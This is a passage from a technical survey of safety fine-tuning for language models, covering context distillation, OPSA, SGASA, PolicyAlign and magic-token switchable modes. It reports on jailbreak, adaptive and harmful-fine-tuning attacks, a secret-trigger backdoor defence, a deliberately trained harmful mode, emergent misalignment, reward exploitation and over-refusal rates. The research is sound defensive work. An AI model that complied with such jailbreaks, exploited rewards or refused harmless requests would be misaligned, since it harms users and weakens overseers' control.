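| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 → 19.0 → 15.4 | 0.2 → 24.4 → 7.6 | 51.7 → 44.3 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 → 13.8 → 3.9 | 0.0 → 7.6 → 20.8 | 71.4 → 67.8 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 → 1.1 → 1.9 | 0.5 → 14.9 → 11.3 | 84.0 → 83.3 → 86.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 73.3 → 42.0 → 32.3 | 0.5 → 27.0 → 8.7 | 61.2 → 57.6 → 60.9 |
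| DeepSeek 8B | 54.8 → 10.0 → 8.8 | 0.5 → 14.6 → 8.1 | 73.0 → 71.1 → 71.8 |

OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe on reasoning in all five models and on safety in four. Over-refusal fell in four models but nearly tripled in Qwen3-1.7B. Reasoning scores rose by an average of 3.0 points, and a good part of that gain came from HumanEval, a programming test on which each model gave one answer per problem. School maths scores rose by only 0.9 points.

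OPSA needs no preference pairs or reward model, but it is not ordinary SFT. The training answers change as the model changes, and the target for each token is a full set of probabilities instead of one correct token. Good results from OPSA are therefore evidence that a team can do without preference optimisation, but they are not evidence that ordinary SFT is enough.

### Training on even fewer tokens

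Training could leave most tokens alone if only a few matter for safety. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) builds the teacher by adding a refusal direction to the model's internal activity. It then finds the 50 vocabulary tokens that this change promotes most consistently, and applies the loss only to the model's probabilities for those tokens. Training needs 100 harmful prompts and no general data.

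SafeSteer reduced average attack success against Qwen2.5-7B Instruct from 4.6% to 1.5%, while general ability stayed about the same. Attack success against Llama 3 8B Instruct hardly changed, from 3.8% to 3.5%. None of the 12 tests measured over-refusal, which is a serious gap because the steered teacher also refuses harmless requests.

In the same comparison, W-DOOR, the DOOR variant that gives extra weight to important refusal tokens, caused a much larger loss of ability. Llama 3 8B's score on school maths fell from 66.3% to 1.4%. W-DOOR had kept accuracy on HellaSwag in Zhao, Cai and colleagues' own experiments, but a multiple-choice test can miss a lost ability to work through a problem. DPO on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety pairs preserved the same model's maths ability but raised the success rate of attacks on it from 3.8% to 15.8%.

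EOPSA, Liu and colleagues' method, still uses a teacher with a written instruction but addresses two weaknesses. The teacher often cannot correct an answer that has been harmful for many tokens, so EOPSA starts with answers of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the teacher can reliably correct them. To avoid training on differences in style, it trains only on the tokens where the teacher switches to refusing, checking for risk or naming a harm, an average of 4 to 7 per answer.

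Three models gave safe answers to harmful requests more often with EOPSA than with OPSA, and scored 0.7 to 1.8 points higher on reasoning. Over-refusal fell clearly in one model, barely changed in another and rose in the third.

Liu and colleagues' tests of answer length also help check Fu and colleagues' account of the early tokens. With plain on-policy self-distillation, most of the benefit came from the opening tokens. Training Qwen3-1.7B on just the first 32 tokens raised its rate of safe answers from 54.4% to 80.3%. Training on up to 512 tokens raised it to 85.1%, but training on up to 1,024 raised it only to 82.8%.

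### Is on-policy training worth the extra time?

Lee and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation and concluded that ThinkSafe performed nearly as well with far less computation. The table gives their results for Qwen3-0.6B. The safety figure is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the XSTest refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Training | Hours, including data generation | Safety figure (%) | Reasoning average (%) |
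|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.65 | 43.97 |
| ThinkSafe with KL term | 3.45 | 26.4 | 45.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9 | 45.7 |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0 | 45.7 |

The KL variant still uses fixed answers, but for harmless prompts it trains the model to match all of the original model's next-token probabilities instead of only the tokens in the answer. This removed nearly all of the on-policy advantage in reasoning.

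The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. On-policy training also did slightly better than plain ThinkSafe here, so the teams partly disagree about whether a small gain justifies 12 times the hours. Lee and colleagues used a simple refusal instruction for the teacher, while Fu and colleagues searched for a strong one.

The teams also trained different numbers of parameters. After ThinkSafe trained Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA, the model answered 40% of HarmBench's requests harmfully and scored 1 point lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. When Fu and colleagues trained all the parameters, the harmful share fell to 8%, but the model lost 13 points on MATH-500. This larger drop left OPSA more reasoning ability to recover.

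In Liu and colleagues' comparison on three models, OPSA gave safe answers to 4 to 23 percentage points more of the harmful requests than ThinkSafe, but it also refused 4 to 8 points more of the harmless ones. Their average reasoning scores were within a point of each other. OPSA's gain in safety therefore looks more dependable than its gain in reasoning. Its training time may also come down, since EOPSA halved the time spent generating answers compared with plain on-policy self-distillation on the same data.

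Better data might let SFT catch up. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) repeatedly rewrite parts of an expert's answer, favouring versions to which the model assigns higher probability while keeping the content correct. A Qwen 7B model trained on rewritten chemistry answers scored 66.0%, compared with 61.8% for both plain SFT and on-policy self-distillation. It also kept more of its earlier abilities, averaging 58.6% on other tests, compared with 52.0% after plain SFT and 56.8% after self-distillation.

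The rewriting takes a lot of compute, roughly 270,000 generated tokens for an answer of the maximum length, but is done only once, before training. Karan and colleagues did not test safety, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety data, revising it to be closer to what the model would write itself.

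## Can fine-tuning replace a safety prompt?

ThinkSafe and OPSA both use an instruction to get safer behaviour from a model, then train the model to behave that way without the instruction. Developers would like to do the same with long safety prompts and whole policies, because a prompt uses computation in every conversation and anyone who runs an open model can delete it. In one of the most direct tests, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) kept 60% to 67% of the benefit of a safety guideline, and most of the loss was in over-refusal.

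### How context distillation works

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had written a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt made a base model behave like that assistant, but its length of about 4,600 words filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens the model could read at once.

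Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would have a different effect from prompting it with that text. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list has learned that such lists are common, but is not particularly likely to start with 64.

Context distillation instead trains the model to make the predictions it would make if the prompt were there:

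$$L(\theta) = \text{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C),\; p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $X$ is ordinary text from a large collection. In the phishing example, suppose a safety prompt raises the probability of a refusal from 0.2 to 0.6, lowers that of the phishing email from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves that of a harmless explanation at 0.3. The loss starts at 0.50 and reaches zero when the model gives the new probabilities without the prompt.

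Safety studies often use the simpler version seen in ThinkSafe, which is SFT on the model's prompted answers with the prompt removed. Averaged over many sampled answers, this SFT loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so the target is the same. Filtering the answers changes the target. If the researchers discard every phishing email, the target becomes 0.67 for the refusal and 0.33 for the explanation, which is safer than the prompted model.

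Askell and colleagues found that larger models produced about as little toxic text after distillation as with the prompt. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation makes the model slightly worse. They were judging helpfulness and honesty, so the result is little evidence of how the distilled model handles harmful requests. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) later extended the method to instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

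### Llama 2's safety pipeline

Context distillation was the last of three parts of Llama 2's safety training. In the first, annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe answers for SFT. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Touvron and colleagues therefore stopped collecting demonstrations and switched entirely to RLHF, with a separate reward model for safety.

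This was a good reason to move beyond SFT when people wrote the demonstrations, but it is a weaker one now that strong models write most of them.

More safety data in the RLHF stage made the model safer without lowering its average helpfulness score, but it also increased needless refusals. With all the safety data, the model needlessly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

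For the third part, the team generated safety prompts from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible" and "wise". If annotators had labelled the type of risk, the team used a more specific prompt that outlined a good answer. For misinformation, for example, they told the model to correct the false claim first and then give evidence. Answers written with these specific prompts scored higher on safety than those written with general ones.

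Distillation could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, so the team used it only on adversarial prompts. Even there, it sometimes replaced a good answer with vague warnings. The team therefore used the safety reward model to score the answers written with and without the safety prompt, and kept the answer written with the prompt only if it scored higher. A team using SFT alone would need another way to score answers, since Llama 2's reward model was trained on preference data.

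Touvron and colleagues do not report how much of the safety prompt's effect the finished model kept. Prompts still affected the model after training, though, since adding the original system prompt made it refuse many more safe requests in Röttger and colleagues' tests.

### SGASA: a guideline written by the model

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, tested the same models with a guideline in the prompt and after training without it. Their method, SGASA, starts with a small set of requests labelled harmful or harmless:

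1. The model generates more requests of both kinds and writes a guideline for telling them apart.
2. It applies the guideline to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It then rewrites the guideline after seeing up to eight mistakes of each kind, and repeats this until there are four revisions.
3. It scores all five versions on another 200 requests and keeps the best.
4. It answers requests with the guideline in its prompt. A rule-based check keeps only refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
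5. SFT trains the model on 200 requests of each kind with these answers, leaving out the guideline.
6. For an optional DPO stage, the SFT model answers requests several times without the guideline. Training uses 240 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which their developer had already post-trained, so it shows what SFT adds to a finished model. The combined score in the table averages the other two columns, which give shares of WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

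| Model | Setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 0.486 | 0.967 | 0.726 |
| | Guideline in the prompt | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.960 |
| | SFT, no guideline | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| | SFT and DPO, no guideline | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 0.524 | 0.962 | 0.743 |
| | Guideline in the prompt | 0.924 | 0.962 | 0.943 |
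| | SFT, no guideline | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.876 |
| | SFT and DPO, no guideline | 0.943 | 0.819 | 0.881 |

The share of the guideline's benefit that SFT kept is the gain after SFT divided by the gain with the guideline:

$$\text{8B: } \frac{0.867 - 0.726}{0.960 - 0.726} \approx 60\% \qquad \text{14B: } \frac{0.876 - 0.743}{0.943 - 0.743} \approx 67\%$$

These figures combine two very different results. The 14-billion-parameter model was slightly safer after SFT than with the guideline. Its only loss was in over-refusal, as it refused 3.8% of harmless requests with the guideline and 19.1% after SFT. The smaller model kept 88% of the guideline's safety gain, while its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 3.8% to 16.7%.

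One possible reason is that a prompted model can check each request against the guideline's exceptions, whereas a model fine-tuned on 400 examples learns a cruder rule. In one case, a user asked for a whimsical farewell scene that stressed consent. The 8-billion-parameter SFT model reasoned that it should write the scene but refused. After DPO, it wrote the scene.

However, DPO did not reliably improve the balance. It changed the combined score by −0.007 in one model and +0.005 in the other. Human ratings of the SFT models' answers differed from the automatic scores by 0.069 on average, so neither change means much.

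Keeping a safety prompt worked better than SFT on WildJailbreak requests. A short, fixed safety prompt gave the untrained models combined scores of 0.909 and 0.902, and a prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies gave 0.896 and 0.928. If WildJailbreak were the only concern, a developer who controls the system prompt would have little reason to replace a safety prompt with this training.

### More examples, other tests and adaptive attacks

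The models became safer with more SFT examples, but beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind, both answered far fewer harmless requests. Across the training sizes tested, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely rose from 0.629 to 0.981. The combined score was highest at 200 examples of each kind for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

Half of this data was harmless requests with helpful answers, yet the model still over-refused. SFT may still be able to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained with SFT on far more data refused very few disguised harmless requests. Some of SGASA's loss may come from using so little data and mixing in no general instructions.

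The next table shows how the models did on other tests, all without the guideline. Each cell gives the results before training, after SFT and after DPO. MaliciousEducator contains harmful requests presented as educational, and its results use the same combined score used earlier. The other rows are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousEducator, combined score | 0.533 → 0.878 → 0.844 | 0.489 → 0.933 → 0.911 |
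| StrongREJECT requests answered harmfully | 5.4 → 0.3 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 0.0 → 0.3 |
| HarmBench requests answered harmfully | 63.0 → 41.0 → 41.0 | 60.0 → 33.0 → 30.0 |
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 2.8 → 4.4 → 4.9 | 0.0 → 1.2 → 0.4 |
| First adaptive attack succeeded | 76.0 → 51.0 → 46.0 | 54.0 → 28.0 → 51.0 |
| Second adaptive attack succeeded | 84.0 → 58.0 → 65.0 | 82.0 → 57.6 → 64.0 |

The gain on MaliciousEducator is impressive because the training data came only from WildJailbreak. SFT achieved 79% of the improvement from a guideline written for MaliciousEducator on the 8-billion-parameter model, and 98% on the larger one. Both SFT models also beat the two fixed prompts on this dataset. Over-refusal hardly rose on XSTest, which suggests that SFT increases refusals of harmless requests mainly when they are written like jailbreaks.

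The adaptive attacks adjusted their prompts to each model, with about 12 attempts per harmful behaviour. SFT lowered the attacks' success rate by 24 to 26 percentage points, but they still worked 28% to 58% of the time. Adding DPO made the models easier to attack than SFT alone in three of the four cases. The comparison did not include a model with the guideline in its prompt, so it is unclear whether prompting would have resisted the attacks better.

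### When training beats the prompt

Training can also make a model safer than the prompt it replaces would. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger language model to write harmful requests that violate a given safety policy. For their SFT baseline, that model also wrote the safe answers. PolicyAlign itself uses on-policy self-distillation, as OPSA does, and puts the policy in the teacher's prompt. OPSA's teacher is frozen, but PolicyAlign's is slowly updated to match the model being trained.

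The table gives percentages. The first column averages results on four sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the last averages results on tests of knowledge, science and maths.

| Model | Setting | Attacks succeeded | XSTest prompts fully answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Untrained | 19.3 | 92.0 | 24.7 |
| | Policy in the prompt | 8.2 | 68.8 | 25.1 |
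| | SFT, no policy | 5.6 | 73.2 | 21.3 |
| | PolicyAlign, no policy | 4.7 | 90.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Untrained | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| | Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| | SFT, no policy | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| | PolicyAlign, no policy | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Untrained | 23.9 | 96.4 | 51.8 |
| | Policy in the prompt | 7.5 | 82.4 | 50.3 |
| | SFT, no policy | 3.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
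| | PolicyAlign, no policy | 3.0 | 90.4 | 52.1 |

Both kinds of training made all three models safer than the policy in the prompt did. But SFT learned from a stronger teacher, while the prompted models had to apply the policy themselves, so this comparison is a less direct test than SGASA of whether SFT preserves a prompt's effect. PolicyAlign used no outside answers, but its teacher was a prompted copy of the model that changed during training. As the model became safer, the teacher could too, so the model could become safer than the original prompted version.

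SFT lowered general ability scores by 3 to 6 points, which neither the prompt nor PolicyAlign did. This fits the earlier evidence that imitating another model's answers can harm reasoning.

Putting PolicyAlign's policy in the prompt caused many needless refusals, and fine-tuning with PolicyAlign avoided most of them. It trained only on harmful requests, so it may have changed the model's responses to harmless ones relatively little. By contrast, SGASA's guideline caused almost no extra refusals when it was in the prompt, partly because the model had revised it to avoid them. Replacing a prompt with fine-tuning can therefore reduce or increase needless refusals, depending on how good the prompt was.

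Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that training could outperform the prompt. Their safety prompt was for classifying text, and they used datasets of tweets and hate speech. The results are accuracy percentages on 500 test items.

| Model | Untrained | Safety prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
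| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The off-policy method trains on answers that the prompted teacher wrote in advance, so it is close to SFT. The off-policy method beat the prompt in every model, though by only two points in Llama 3.1. With 500 items, the differences between the two training methods are too small to matter much. But in a separate test of learning the safety prompt, a smaller Qwen model scored about four points higher on medical questions after on-policy training than after off-policy training.

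These results show that context distillation can preserve a prompt's instructions, but not how well it preserves refusals, because recognising hateful text is a different task from declining to write it.

### Which prompts are worth distilling?

Context distillation can only pass on an effect that the prompt has. This may explain why Wang, Zhu and colleagues gained almost nothing from Self-Align, an older method from *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). Self-Align generates training answers from 16 general principles written by people, and was designed to build an assistant, Dromedary, with very little human annotation.

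On WildJailbreak, the SFT version of Self-Align changed the combined scores of three Qwen3 models by between −0.005 and +0.002, and the DPO version lowered all three. On MaliciousEducator, the largest gain was 0.055. Broad principles probably changed these models' answers to disguised requests very little, so SFT gave the models almost nothing new to imitate.

The wording of SGASA's guidelines made a large difference too. Qwen3-4B wrote a guideline that treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to help, while Qwen3-8B wrote one that called for refusing harmful acts even in fiction. Qwen3-4B's combined score on WildJailbreak was 0.776 with its own guideline in the prompt and 0.928 with Qwen3-8B's, so it could follow a good guideline even though it had failed to write one.

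Fu and colleagues directly tested whether a prompt's effect is related to the result of training. For OPSA, they chose three instructions that turned between 9% and 78% of a model's answers from unsafe to safe. In each of three models, instructions that changed more answers led to a safer model after training, with no corresponding rise in over-refusal. Three instructions is a small sample, but the instructions are unlikely to have ranked in the same order in all three models by chance.

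The choice of training requests matters for the same reason. Wu and colleagues rank each request $x$ by

$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_T \mid x)$$

where $y_S$ is the model's answer without the policy, $y_T$ is its answer with the policy, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives an answer when it can't see the policy. If the averages are −0.4 and −1.6, the score is 1.2, so the policy has led to an answer that the model would be unlikely to give by itself. If both are −0.4, the request probably has little to teach.

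Training Qwen2.5 7B on the highest-scoring requests cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 12.4%, compared with 25.9% for training on the same number of randomly chosen requests. Wu and colleagues found little difference between the two models on XSTest, so the safer model was not simply refusing more.

Some researchers doubt that a prompted model makes a good teacher. Li and colleagues compared a prompted teacher with SafeSteer's, which adds a refusal direction to the model's internal activity. The prompted teacher answered more harmful requests in all four models. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found that, in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, prompts that set a persona or an output format changed the intermediate computation deeply, while safety prompts barely affected it. The paper recommends deeper interventions, including training. Still, some written instructions do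 have a strong effect. SGASA's guideline nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely.

### Adding a new guideline after training

Prompts can still be useful after safety training. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), which uses guidelines about how to reason instead of a list of forbidden topics. They instructed GPT-4o to think in steps, check its reasoning, score how safe that reasoning was and base the final answer on the score. They kept responses that followed these guidelines and refused the harmful request, then removed the guidelines from the prompts.

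They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on 5,000 harmful requests with these responses, plus 30,000 ordinary examples. They also trained a comparison model to refuse the same harmful requests directly. Across four types of jailbreak, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded an average of 61.4% of the time after refusal training and 16.3% after SRG.

This gain depended on more than step-by-step reasoning. In smaller runs, one type of jailbreak succeeded 31.5% of the time after refusal training and 30.0% after training on step-by-step reasoning. Adding self-checks reduced this to 11.0%, and requiring the answer to follow the safety score reduced it to 4.5%. The tests of usefulness covered maths, programming and tool use but not over-refusal, so the full method may also have made the models more cautious with harmless requests. The experiments also didn't test a model without this training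 that had the same guidelines in its prompt, so they can't show how much of the guidelines' effect SFT kept.

Wang, Qin and colleagues then tried PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its prompts based on the model's replies. Many successful attacks used invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers wrote a new guideline about these and added it to the prompt at inference. The table shows attack success in percent.

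| Model | No guideline | New guideline in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusal training | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 70B, refusal training | 94.0 | 84.0 |
| 8B, SRG | 68.0 | 14.0 |
| 70B, SRG | 58.0 | 4.0 |

The low rates in the last two rows probably overstate the protection against new attacks, because Wang, Qin and colleagues wrote the guideline with the tested attacks in mind. Even so, the guideline did little for models trained to refuse directly but made a large difference to models trained to reason about safety before answering.

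## What happens when a safety prompt used in training is missing at inference?

SGASA leaves its guideline out of the training input, so the model is trained to respond safely to the request alone. If a safety prompt is kept in the training input, the model may learn to respond safely only when that prompt is present. How much the model relies on the prompt depends on the rest of the training data. In one direct test, a model kept about four-fifths of its safety gain when its system prompt was removed.

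### How safety becomes conditional

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse the phishing request depends on two adjustable numbers. The number $a$ counts in every context, while $b$ counts only when a safety prompt is present:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(a + bc)$$

Here $c$ is 1 with the prompt and 0 without it. Before training, $a = -1.39$ and $b = 0$, so the model refuses 20% of the time with or without the prompt. SFT then trains it on refusals, always with the prompt present. The loss depends only on the sum $a + b$, so each step raises both numbers by the same amount. When the model refuses 90% of the time with the prompt, $a$ is 0.41 and $b$ is 1.79. It then refuses 60% of the time without the prompt, although it was never trained on refusals without it.

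This result changes if the data also contains harmful answers to requests without the prompt. Those examples push $a$ down, so $b$ has to grow to compensate. With $a = -2.20$ and $b = 4.39$, the model still refuses 90% of the time with the prompt but only 10% without it. Refusals without the prompt would have the opposite effect. A real model has billions of parameters and need not split the change evenly, but training similarly pushes it to rely on the prompt when the prompt helps predict which kind of answer follows.

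*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this effect as a defence. It simulated a customer who uploads 100 harmful examples to a fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training. The service adds 11 safety examples, each starting with a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, and later puts the same prompt before every user's request.

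Without a defence, attacks on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model succeeded 94.9% of the time. Adding the 11 safety examples reduced this to 34.9% without the secret prompt and 3.6% with it. The defence was weaker on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the corresponding rates were 75.6%, 60.0% and 14.9%. The harmful examples never contained the secret prompt, so it was a reliable sign that a safe answer would follow. The method suits a company that controls every input, but anyone running an open model could leave the prompt out.

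### Magic tokens: three behaviours in one model

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, taught a model three behaviours in a single SFT stage. Qwen3-8B first wrote three answers to each of about 11,000 English safety prompts: a safe and constructive answer, an unfiltered harmful one and a refusal. The team gave each behaviour its own "magic token", a random eight-character string in the system prompt. They then trained the model on all three kinds of answer, along with general conversations, using the ordinary SFT loss.

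At inference, the developer chooses a behaviour by adding its token to a system prompt that users cannot see. The harmful mode is meant for internal testing. A second version of the model was also trained on Chinese data, with extra tokens for the American and Chinese safety policies.

The team's own safety classifier gave each answer 0 points if it was unsafe, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and constructive. The table gives the two-language model's English results as percentages of the maximum score.

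| Setting | Average of five tests | Jailbreaks | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 69.05 | 60.33 | 87.00 |
| Safe token | 97.45 | 94.30 | 96.00 | 99.44 |
| No system prompt | 93.97 | 87.40 | 89.83 | 98.56 |
| Random token | 90.83 | 83.35 | 84.83 | 95.89 |

The share of the average gain that remained without a system prompt is

$$\frac{93.97 - 78.29}{97.45 - 78.29} \approx 82\%$$

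On jailbreaks, the model kept 73% of its safety gain without a system prompt and 57% with a random token. Its safety therefore depended partly on the prompt used in training, especially for the hardest requests.

Si and colleagues attribute the safe default to Qwen3-8B's earlier training, but that cannot fully explain it, because the fine-tuned model scored almost 16 points higher than the original even without a system prompt. Fine-tuning may have made the default safer because two of the three behaviours it taught were safe. A random token may have done worse than no prompt because it resembles the token for harmful answers as much as the token for safe ones.

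The scores also don't show how the answers got worse. A drop of 3.5 points could mean that 7% of answers changed from constructive help to refusals, or that 3.5% changed from constructive help to harmful answers. The second would be much worse, but the published breakdown of answer types covers only the three magic tokens.

### Can labelled bad answers replace DPO?

The English-only version scored 97.55 with its safe token, close to the 97.58 of a model trained with SFT on the safe answers and then with DPO. The DPO pairs came from the same three kinds of answer, with safe answers preferred to refusals and both preferred to harmful answers. A model trained with SFT on the safe answers alone, without tokens, scored 93.03.

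SFT can therefore benefit from harmful answers if the input labels them. Although the averages don't show it, DPO did slightly better on jailbreaks (97.75 to 95.50), and the token method did slightly better on HarmBench (94.83 to 93.17).

The DPO model does not need a token, so it has an advantage if the system prompt might be missing. Without a system prompt, the two-language token model scored 93.97, closer to plain SFT than to DPO. The comparison is rough because that model's training data differed, but it suggests that single-stage SFT matched DPO only when the right token was present.

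All these runs started from a finished instruct model, not a base model. The in-house classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 2,540 answers. In a further check by majority vote of three openly available judges, 97.4% of answers were safe with the safe token, compared with 70.8% for the original model. This check did not cover the trained model without its token.

Training a harmful mode into a model also creates a risk. With the harmful token, the English-only model gave harmful answers to 71% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Because of this risk, Si and colleagues kept the two-language model private and released a version without the harmful mode.

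### Adding the safety prompt only at inference

Developers who fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular job normally use the same prompt in training and at inference. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that this can be a mistake when the prompt is a safety prompt.

Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K's school maths problems, either with Llama 2's safety prompt in every training input or without it. They then tested both versions with and without the prompt. For the study, they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests for malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. All results are percentages.

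| Fine-tuning | Attacks succeeded, no safety prompt | Attacks succeeded, safety prompt | Maths solved, no safety prompt | Maths solved, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 0.00 | 20.3 | 6.5 |
| Maths without the safety prompt | 11.00 | 1.08 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| Maths with the safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.08 | 31.6 | 33.5 |

At inference, the model trained with the safety prompt was less safe with the prompt than without it. Conditional learning is a likely explanation. The maths examples contained no refusals, so the model may have learned from them to comply with whatever followed the safety prompt. Training without the prompt seems to have preserved more of the prompt's original effect.

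Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at inference. Compared with using the prompt at both stages, this lowered attack success from 27.00% to 4.50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 48.00% to 19.00% on a Mistral 7B model. It also lowered Llama 2's maths score by 3.5 percentage points.

These runs had no safety examples, but another experiment added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers from Bianchi and colleagues' data. One version included the safety prompt in every maths and safety example. Attacks from DirectHarm4 succeeded 2.50% of the time with the prompt, 1.50% without it and 0.00% with a neutral instruction from Alpaca. Removing the prompt did not make attacks more successful here. The prompt had appeared with every example, so it could not help the model predict when to refuse. Llama 2 also refused most harmful requests before this training,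 which would have made the prompt less necessary.

The same model did worse on 100 requests that began like maths problems and ended by asking for a social media post promoting dangerous behaviour. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time with the safety prompt, 10% without it and 6% with the neutral instruction. The original model's rates were between 0% and 4%. The safety examples had worked well for direct requests but less well for harmful requests that resembled the maths data. Each of these results comes from one training run.

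In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested the recommendation on a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, with harmful examples mixed into the fine-tuning data. Adding a safety prompt only at inference reduced harmful answers from an average of 49.4% to 11.7%, slightly better than the 15.2% for the secret-prompt method. With the safety prompt, the rate rose from 3.7% when harmful examples made up 5% of the data to 19.7% when they made up 25%. A safety prompt can restore some of the original behaviour, but it becomes less effective as the share of harmful training examples grows.

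### Why Meta dropped Llama 2's default prompt

Llama 2 had a similar mismatch by design. Context distillation left the safety prompts out of the training input, but Touvron and colleagues used a safety prompt in their published evaluations. Meta's code originally included that prompt by default.

Meta later recommended removing the default prompt to reduce false refusals, according to an update note mirrored on the code-hosting platform OpenI. Röttger and colleagues report that Meta did so after criticism, including their own early XSTest results. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fully comply with any of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, with or without the default prompt, although partial refusals rose from one to five when it was removed.

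Lyu and colleagues' tests of the 7-billion-parameter model suggest that removing the prompt makes it slightly less safe, with attack success on DirectHarm4 rising from below 1% to 2.75%. Removing the prompt by default looks reasonable given how much the prompt had increased over-refusal. But the change also meant Meta's published safety results no longer described the model in its default setting. The loss of safety could be larger for developers who fine-tuned the model and kept the new default at inference, because attack success reached 11.00% in that setting after maths training.

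### Inoculation prompting

Conditional learning can also help when training data contains an unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt that requests the trait during SFT, then remove the prompt at inference.

In their simplest example, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. The team wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training inputs. Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals.

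The SFT loss may explain why this works. Suppose the model would choose Spanish with probability 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The loss from choosing the language is then 4.61 without the prompt but only 0.05 with it. Because the loss is already low with the prompt, training puts little pressure on the model to change its behaviour when the prompt is absent. The capitals are still unlikely even with the prompt, so the model has to learn them.

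Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour in tests without the prompt.

The prompt had to describe the unwanted behaviour; a very similar prompt about coding that did not mention errors failed to prevent emergent misalignment. But Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven setups and concluded that part of the reported benefit comes from using any fixed prompt in training and removing it for the test. Rephrasing the prompt across examples sometimes helped wanted traits carry over, but often let unwanted ones carry over too.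 Both explanations could be right, and their importance could vary between setups.

It can be hard to find a prompt that requests the trait strongly enough. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts requesting harmful advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the untrained models refused. A prompt to play a villainous adviser worked better. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also cites evidence that inoculation gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning when models learn to exploit flaws in their rewards.

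### The unwanted trait can return

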